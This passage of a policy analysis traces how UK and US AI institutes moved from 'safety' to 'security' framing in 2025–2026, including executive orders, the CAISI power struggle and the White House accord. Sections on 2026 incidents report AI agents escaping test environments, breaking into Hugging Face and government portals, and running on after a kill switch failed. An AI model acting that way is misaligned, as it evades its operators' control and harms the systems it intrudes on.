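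Officials' statements about how much the institute's work changed are hard to reconcile. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Yet the same press release announced that, from that day, national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

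Hogarth was partly right, because the institute had planned since 2023 to test whether models could help with weapons and hacking. But those plans also covered bias and damage to democracy. The institute expanded its security work and gave up part of its original remit. "Won't change" accurately describes the work of the scientists who were already testing models for help with pathogens, but it would mislead anyone who had expected tests for discrimination.

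The strongest public objection came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle, its associate director. Birtwistle accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security, and he praised fast action on crime, but he objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He said they had previously promised to tackle such harms through that institute, and that it was unclear whether they still had a plan.

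In a letter ten days after the announcement, Kyle said his department would deal with bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and through its AI assurance programme. He did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias before their release, which the institute had been well placed to do.

Kyle thought the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", while Birtwistle thought it was "out of step with what the public wants". Neither offered survey evidence. Both cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Birtwistle for its finding that AI can amplify social and political biases, and Kyle for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

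Kyle's letter is about criminals and weapons, but it also keeps loss of control within the remit of a body with "security" in its name. Most definitions would put loss of control under safety. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", because "a security risk is a security risk".

Kyle took the first step towards securitisation when he spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". But he asked for no exceptional measures, so Parliament and the public had none to accept. The institute gained no power over companies and no right to act outside normal procedures. The announcement also covered growth at some length, and included an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services and help scientists.

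### America chooses "innovation"

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the American institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. But in the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards".

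The center's new name also doesn't match its duties. Lutnick gave it six tasks, and five of them mention security, adversaries, or defence and intelligence agencies. The center was to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems. The remaining task was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and secure American dominance of international standards. None of the six tasks includes the word "innovation", and "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the center's old name.

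It isn't surprising, then, that people who read the same announcement disagreed about what it meant:

- Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) saw a further sign that the administration was putting innovation first, though it expected the center to go on evaluating safety.
- Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported a move "toward national security and deregulation".
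- Paulo Carvão, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation" and called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Carvão (2025) gave this view the day after the announcement. A month later Carvão put it more strongly, as a turn from reducing long-term risk and accounting to the public towards speed and global competitiveness.
- MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

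Broadband Breakfast's account fits the task list best. MacKenzie was right that testing would continue, and Carvão was right that the administration's priorities had changed, because lobbying against foreign regulation is an unusual duty for a measurement laboratory. Much of the work concerned national security, which the name alone does not show.

The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 is weaker evidence about safety or security framing, because President Trump had told agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that he also announced the change in terminology to the United Nations General Assembly and, in the same period, dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

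### The network chooses "measurement"

The institutes founded their international network in November 2024 as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". In December 2025 they met in San Diego and confirmed a new name that omits the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke about trust, and the announcement also mentioned jobs and adoption. Neither Narayan nor the institute's interim director mentioned adversaries or national security.

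The network's name is therefore not evidence of a turn to security. Its members could have followed Britain and called themselves a network of AI security institutes, but they may have been unable to agree on that. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) shows that the Canadian and Singaporean members still have "safety" in their names, while the French member has "evaluation and security" and the American one had neither word. The members may have settled on "measurement" because all of them do it. No official has given this reason, but it fits the facts better than a common change of purpose.

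### Whether the incidents of 2026 brought "safety" back

In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Congressional Research Service noted "an apparent shift in focus" in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It gave building human values into a system as an example of safety and protecting a system from cyberattacks as an example of security.

More failures of control came to light in September. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that models had got out of test environments. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health portal. In another incident, on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. If events determined official language, these should have favoured "safety", since nobody had attacked anything on purpose.

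The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind did change their language, publicly backing a slower pace of development. Trump made his remark about a hoax in the same month, so the incidents did not bring the word "safety" back into favour at the top of the US government.

However, American security policy already used the language of control. In his June memorandum to the national security agencies, Trump asked for systems that were "steerable, and controllable". He signed it before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot explain the wording, and an army has its own reasons to want weapons and software that obey orders.

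The British government responded by increasing funding but kept much the same language. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be "Security Advisor" to an AI taskforce. In October ministers promised the institute an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the plans as funding for AI safety, but the government's statement was about resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". That phrase could cover a model that acts without instructions, though "AI-enabled" suggests a person using AI as a tool.

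The AI Security Institute still used the word "safe" in October 2026, when its home page described governments' role in making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its directors published at the end of November, uses the security name.

So the incidents revived official interest in control, at least in Britain, but did not restore "safety" to any of the names. British officials had little need to restore it, since Kyle had already placed risks from the models themselves within the institute's remit. Outside commentators have adapted in the same way. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites agents that hack governments, terrorists who try to exploit language models, and calls for a pause in development as reasons why founding the institute now looks shrewd.

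### What three studies of official texts found

Names and speeches are a small sample, chosen by the people who want attention for them. Three research teams have looked at longer documents.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 "speech acts" about AI in the United States from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

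They found arguments from both threat and risk inside the US government. In Biden's Executive Order 14110, "regulation" made up 20.3% of the codings and "militarization" 1.6%. The proportions were 3.3% and 10.7% in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president. That report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientific statements presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, which the researchers call *macrosecuritisation*. Some of these argued from risk and others from threat. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, asked for research and international governance but not for extraordinary measures. The researchers class a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety as an argument from threat because it ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics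 and nuclear war.

The researchers prefer an institutional explanation for the split within government. A security commission writes about enemies because that is its job, while a government-wide White House order reads more like regulation. They also consider whether the president matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because a Trump order from 2020 is closer to the risk-based ones. There are too few documents to separate the two explanations. The researchers also chose the texts themselves and don't report checking whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

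The collection ends in 2024, before any of the institutes changed their names, so it cannot show a shift in 2025. If anything, it counts against the simple claim that security displaced safety that year, because the argument from threat was already well developed in 2019.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. To measure how closely two terms x and y were associated, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

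NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they only appear together. For each set, the table gives the term most closely associated with "safety" or the Chinese *anquan*. Some of Guo and Zhang's column headings are out of order, so the counts follow the reading of the columns that reproduces their scores.

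| Texts | Closest term | Score | Windows with that term | Of these, windows with "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word but regulate different things. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They argue that no amount of technical adjustment would align these regimes.

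The counts are too small to support such a broad conclusion. If a 15-word window moves one word at a time, every use of a word falls into 15 windows. The American result therefore seems to come from a single use of "robustness", perhaps in a list of desirable qualities. By the same calculation, the Chinese result comes from about nine uses of "stability". The European result is much firmer, but it may simply reflect the EU AI Act's repeated use of the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights".

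Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", the comparison sets a broad Chinese word against a narrower English one. The American texts include Executive Order 14110, which Trump later rescinded, but Guo and Zhang pool all three years, so their comparison cannot show whether American language changed when he took office. They acknowledge that policy texts record how governments intend to act, and that enforcement may differ.

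Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on five subjects, including "national security" and "safety & security". They developed it with 91 model policies, most of them American, and then tried it on 883 US public-sector documents from a Georgetown University database. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words.
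2. A language model turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for 31 short definitions, such as "export controls" or "incident reporting".
3. For each definition, the tool finds the most similar passage in the policy and keeps that passage's score.
4. It combines the scores with fixed weights. Testing and evaluation counts for 25% of "safety & security", for example, and defence and military uses count for 20% of "national security".

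The 20 model policies that the team had filed under "safety & security" scored slightly higher on national security, averaging 54.7 out of 100, than on safety and security, where they averaged 53.3. Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting a system from hackers serves both safety and national security.

The subjects probably do overlap, as the team says, but the method exaggerates the overlap. Both sets of definitions include cybersecurity, so a policy about hacking raises both scores. Most similarity scores also fall between 40 and 65 whatever the subject, which the team thinks may partly reflect how such language models represent text. A gap of 1.4 points means very little on that scale. The test on the larger collection is more informative. The team's tool and two commercial language models sorted documents in broadly similar ways for antitrust,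 civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly over which documents belonged under national security and which under safety.

The tool puts safety and security in one category, which is a basic limitation for judging whether officials have moved from one to the other. It also detects only whether a policy discusses a subject. The team acknowledges that a clause exempting developers from testing could score as highly as one requiring them to test.

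Word counts in general share this weakness. Lutnick's statement told the center to test models for help with biological and chemical weapons, which the British government had called safety work in 2023. But a search of the statement for "safety" would find only the institute's old name, which could wrongly suggest that the subject had vanished. Counts also miss half of what the Copenhagen School means by securitisation. They can show that a speaker made a claim, but researchers need to look at votes, budgets, secrecy rules and the division of work between agencies to learn whether an audience accepted it and whether officials then did something exceptional. Even for studying language, none of the three teams made the most useful comparison, which would be between documents of the same kind from one agency before and after it changed its name.

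## Which agencies lead in the United States

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the civilian Commerce Department, became the government's main tester of frontier models when it opened in 2023. By 2026, security officials had taken on formal roles in AI policy. The director of the NSA decides which models count as dangerously capable of hacking, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the president's task force on AI. But White House officials still made most of the decisions that affected AI companies that year, and it was the Commerce Department that formally blocked two models.

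The evidence for who decided what is uneven. Trump's orders are public, so anyone can check which jobs he gave each agency. Reports of who argued with whom depend mostly on anonymous officials, who may have wanted to help one side.

### How Commerce's lead weakened

Under Biden, the Commerce Department led AI testing through NIST, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, but companies took part voluntarily and kept the final say on what to release. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for strengthening the center.

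The White House began to intervene openly in April 2026, when it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after CAISI appointed him director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also describes a director whom the government hired and then fired within days.

The motive for the director's removal is less certain. Transformer links it partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed officials who gave a similar explanation. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". After Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon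 designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. If the officials are right, CAISI lost its director over a contract dispute that had little to do with its model testing.

Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may also have asked two White House officials to help him manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's policy on hacking. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this account to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information. The account became public six months later and depends on that one unnamed person. If it is accurate, Commerce was sharing control of CAISI about two months before Trump signed any order on the subject.

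In May, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

### Executive Order 14409: who does what

Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. It divides the work on AI and hacking among several agencies. The table follows the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service calculated the dates from the deadlines.

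| Task | Who carries it out | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a classified test of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST | 1 August 2026 |
| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, science adviser, director of CISA, other defence officials as appropriate | 1 August 2026 for the threshold |
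| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST | 1 August 2026 |
| Set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Help public bodies and critical infrastructure get defensive tools | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director | 2 July 2026 |
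| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney general | Nobody | No date |

NIST's place in the table shows how much influence Commerce had lost. The agencies designing the process must consult NIST but can ignore its advice. The NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST when he determines which models cross the threshold. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether he also sets the threshold, but if he does, he doesn't have to consult NIST on that either.

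The NSA director makes the final decision on whether the order covers a model, but no agency gains a say in whether the developer may release it. For example, a developer training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the director decides that it is, the developer may let officials examine it early and then work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids, which will get the model before the public does. The developer can decline at each stage. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

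The order is also almost entirely about hacking. It gives no agency the job of testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. CAISI could keep leading that work by default, but the order does not protect its role.

Treasury is a less obvious choice than the NSA to lead the design of a hacking test. Banks are an attractive target for hackers, and the order lists community banks among the organisations that need better defences. Personal influence may also matter, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who pushed for security to count for more in testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that the order does not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

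### NSPM-11: the memorandum without Commerce

Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive on how military and intelligence agencies should buy, adapt and control AI. The 15 addressees of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) include the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, energy and homeland security, the attorney general, and the heads of the CIA and the FBI. They also include the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, but not the commerce secretary. The memorandum does not mention NIST or CAISI.

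Several of the memorandum's assignments resemble work that CAISI was already doing or that Lutnick had given it a year earlier:

- The defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA are to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint red-team exercises and help against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a copycat model on another model's answers.
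- The Director of National Intelligence is to collect and analyse information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Lutnick had told CAISI to look for hidden dangers in adversaries' systems.
- The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
- The same agencies, with the Defense Department, are to set baseline security practices for that AI.

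The Journal saw CAISI's absence from the section on AI threats as a sign that the center was losing influence. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, also sees a change, contrasting Biden's use of a civilian standards body with an approach that "brings testing in-house". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside him, finds more continuity than change in the policy for national security agencies.

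Much of the apparent change follows from the memorandum's subject. NIST's guidelines under Biden's order never covered national security systems, so there is no reason to expect NIST to test software for the army. Horowitz is persuasive on this point. The partnerships with developers are harder to explain this way, because CAISI already had testing agreements with leading companies. Civilian and national security agencies could now each invite the same developer to a red-team exercise, and the memorandum calls for agencies to coordinate only "when practicable".

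The memorandum also gives the security agencies a way to penalize companies that NIST has never had. It directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows and subject to limited waivers. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that wants government business therefore has a reason to listen to the Pentagon, even though it does not regulate AI.

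The memorandum does not contain the word "safety." Biden's 2024 memorandum, which it replaced, prioritized AI safety as well as security, according to the summary in AGORA's database of AI policies (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). But the new memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers unintentional failures and technical malfunctions as well as attacks, and the document calls for agencies to fund research on controllable systems.

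The NSA and the intelligence director must submit their testing methods to the science adviser and the national cyber director for review before publication. Lutnick had reportedly asked the same two White House officials to help run CAISI.

### The contest over CAISI

The struggle inside the administration became public in the week after the order and the memorandum. The Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The article called the order a win for Cairncross and Bessent.

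Opposition to them came from people who wanted different things:

- Some administration officials were annoyed with Cairncross. They thought that the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.
- OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its powers and to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.
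- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's "AI czar", warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. This would be true whoever did the testing, so his warning was no defence of CAISI.

OpenAI's position could reflect self-interest. It had worked with CAISI since the Biden years and knew what to expect, whereas security officials might judge a new model too risky and delay it. Lehane may still be right about the center's skills, since Transformer also writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

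Only part of this account is on the record. OpenAI made its case in a published policy document. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston denied any conflict and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The claims about Cairncross's motives, and about officials who resented him, come from unnamed people. The halt to CAISI's reports is better supported, because members of Congress later asked about it.

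The reported arguments were about who should test AI models and how much delay to accept, not whether AI was a safety problem or a security problem. CAISI already tested whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons, and its defenders wanted it to continue. The Journal traces the change in White House policy to powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. On that account, new capabilities played a larger role than new language about safety or security.

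### The block on Mythos and Fable

The administration's treatment of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, is the best test of who had power in a crisis. By early July 2026, the government had imposed export controls on both.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department administers them for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, so it formally made the decision. In its briefing on Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service compared covered frontier models with sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on arms and dual-use exports, already covers those technologies.

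The department's block on the company offering its model is compatible with the order that Trump had signed in June, even though the order rules out mandatory licences. The ban on licensing limits only what the order itself authorises, and a separate clause leaves each department's existing legal powers untouched, including export control.

The measure was severe for Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a requirement to suspend access to a model, and Transformer writes of a model going offline, which suggests that the measure did more than screen a few foreign buyers.

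Commerce's formal authority did not give its secretary, Lutnick, control. Transformer attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people the president listened to. It names Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, and says Lutnick seems to have had less influence. According to Transformer's summary of Politico's reporting, Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, also weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. So did the staff secretary, a deputy chief of staff and a presidential policy assistant, whose White House jobs were not specific to AI.

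CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it themselves days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House's first response. Yet Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It similarly reports that CAISI played only a marginal role in discussions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved.

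The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a test result changed an official's mind. Transformer also argues that CAISI should have more power, so a story in which politicians ignore the experts suits its argument. But neither the order nor the memorandum gives CAISI a decision to make, which is consistent with its place outside the main group of decision-makers.

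Bessent took positions associated with both the "security" and "innovation" camps. He had wanted security to count for more in testing, but he and Wiles also pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on lifting the block and reopening access to its models. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, meanwhile pushed for terms friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

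The dispute then moved to the voluntary standards the White House was preparing under its June order. Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in them. That would be a partial recovery for the center, although its part in the Mythos decision shows that a technical role may give it little influence once the president's advisers get involved.

### The White House accord

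The next major step bypassed both the NSA and CAISI. On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump met AI executives at the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary commitments titled "White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities".

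The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By researchers' definitions, this is safety work because no adversary is involved.

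Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is another way of saying that no court can enforce it. In early November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. It then set some dates. On 3 December, members of the president's new AI task force met the signatories, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that the White House announced:

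- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a missed promise. But each company will hire its own auditor and answer first to its own board. Banks and listed companies also hire their own auditors, but regulators can punish them for false accounts, and the accord has no comparable penalty.

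### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force at that December meeting dates from 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton's office oversees the US intelligence agencies, so a security body seems to lead.

Clayton has given some support to that reading. In September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development because other countries would continue, according to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The June memorandum had given his office several AI duties before he arrived, since Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows him at his confirmation hearing in July.

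He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. Trump may have chosen him as much for his experience with Wall Street as for his current post, though the president has not said so.

The force's other leaders are a mixed group. The charter, as the media have reported it, names three vice chairs:

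- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civilian regulator that protects consumers and competition.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management.

Two of the four leaders come from security bodies and two from civilian ones. Ferguson is the clearest exception to the move towards security agencies, because the FTC can act against a company that deceives or harms its customers even if no foreign power is involved. Vice-President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The article does not name Lutnick as a member. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, which keeps the final decision in the White House.

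That article relies on other media reports for its account of the charter because the White House had not yet published details about the force. The force is to study risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, along with biological threats and dangers to the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. It has 120 days to send Trump a report on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from 4 October.

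Clayton sounded like a consumer regulator in an interview on 17 October, two weeks after his appointment. He said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites.

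Clayton treated an unauthorised entry into a government website as a product fault, and said the remedy was for the manufacturer to fix the damage and prevent a repeat. Under a strict security framing, the response would instead be to search for the enemy behind the entry. An intelligence chief can evidently use the safety framing, just as a civilian institute can test for threats to national security.

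Clayton's power to enforce any of this is doubtful. The force coordinates and recommends, so a duty to report incidents would have to come from a new law or from an agency that already has the authority to impose it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment. But he said nobody yet knew what authority the role carried or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan, another Democrat, objected that the force had no authorisation from Congress and no lasting strategy.

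The Justice Department has the enforcement powers that Clayton's task force lacks. On 5 November it announced its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's. Under the founding memorandum, as summarised in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department will organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI and guard against misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The new task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the aim was to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

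Blanche's phrase fits a thief or a foreign spy better than it fits a model that breaks into a company on its own. The developer's legal liability when a model does this is still unsettled.

CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was moving closer to the president's staff. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that three of its senior officials would transfer to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they came from separate news organisations and broadly agree. Fall, who had replaced Burns as director, had also resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

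Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others saw an advantage, since staff who work near the president may get more attention and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode gives some support to the second view, because CAISI's tests had little influence when its staff worked at a distance from the decision-makers. Working closer to them could give the tests more influence, but an official who reports to Cairncross would find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him.

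### The bills in Congress

No law sets out CAISI's duties, so everything it does, including its agreements with companies and its tests of foreign models, currently depends on the administration. Some members of Congress want to make the center permanent, which would limit the White House's freedom to reorganize it.

The proposal that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million for it. Some lawmakers had hoped for much more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding another committee's spending ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the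 center do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, comes from Obernolte and Trahan. It would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The center would also license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft stalled over a separate provision to override state AI laws. Most Democrats considered that provision too broad.

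Neither proposal would give the center the power to block a model. A law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or take away its duties, but it would not require the president's advisers to follow the center's advice the next time a model like Mythos alarms them.

Even the center's supporters are unsure that it belongs in Commerce. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, Defense and State, two people told Transformer. The worry is that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth can conflict with a tester's duty to report bad news about a successful product. Energy has expertise in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving the center to Energy or Defense would put it in a department with much larger security duties, but this time the proposal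 would come from people who want to strengthen the center.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in the new Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so Obernolte's would have to be reintroduced in the new one. Clayton's report is due a few weeks later.

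## Which bodies lead in Britain, the European Union, France and China

Britain is a good place to test whether a security framing puts security agencies in charge, because ministers there changed the framing openly and on a known date. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the next 17 months, then moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister. Ministers gave mostly economic reasons for the move.

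### The British institute moves to the centre

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, made the office responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI. It also announced an AI Taskforce that would sit alongside the prime minister's staff. The stated purpose was to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The passage on AI mentions security only in the institute's name.

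The same reorganisation moved the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers of sensitive companies for national security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the new business department. A prime minister who wanted to gather security work around him would probably not have moved that unit out. But official reasons can be incomplete, and the Cabinet Office has long housed the national security adviser's staff, so the institute may end up closer to them whatever Burnham intended.

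The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Under the new structure, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet but divides his job between the Cabinet Office and the business department. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the science department.

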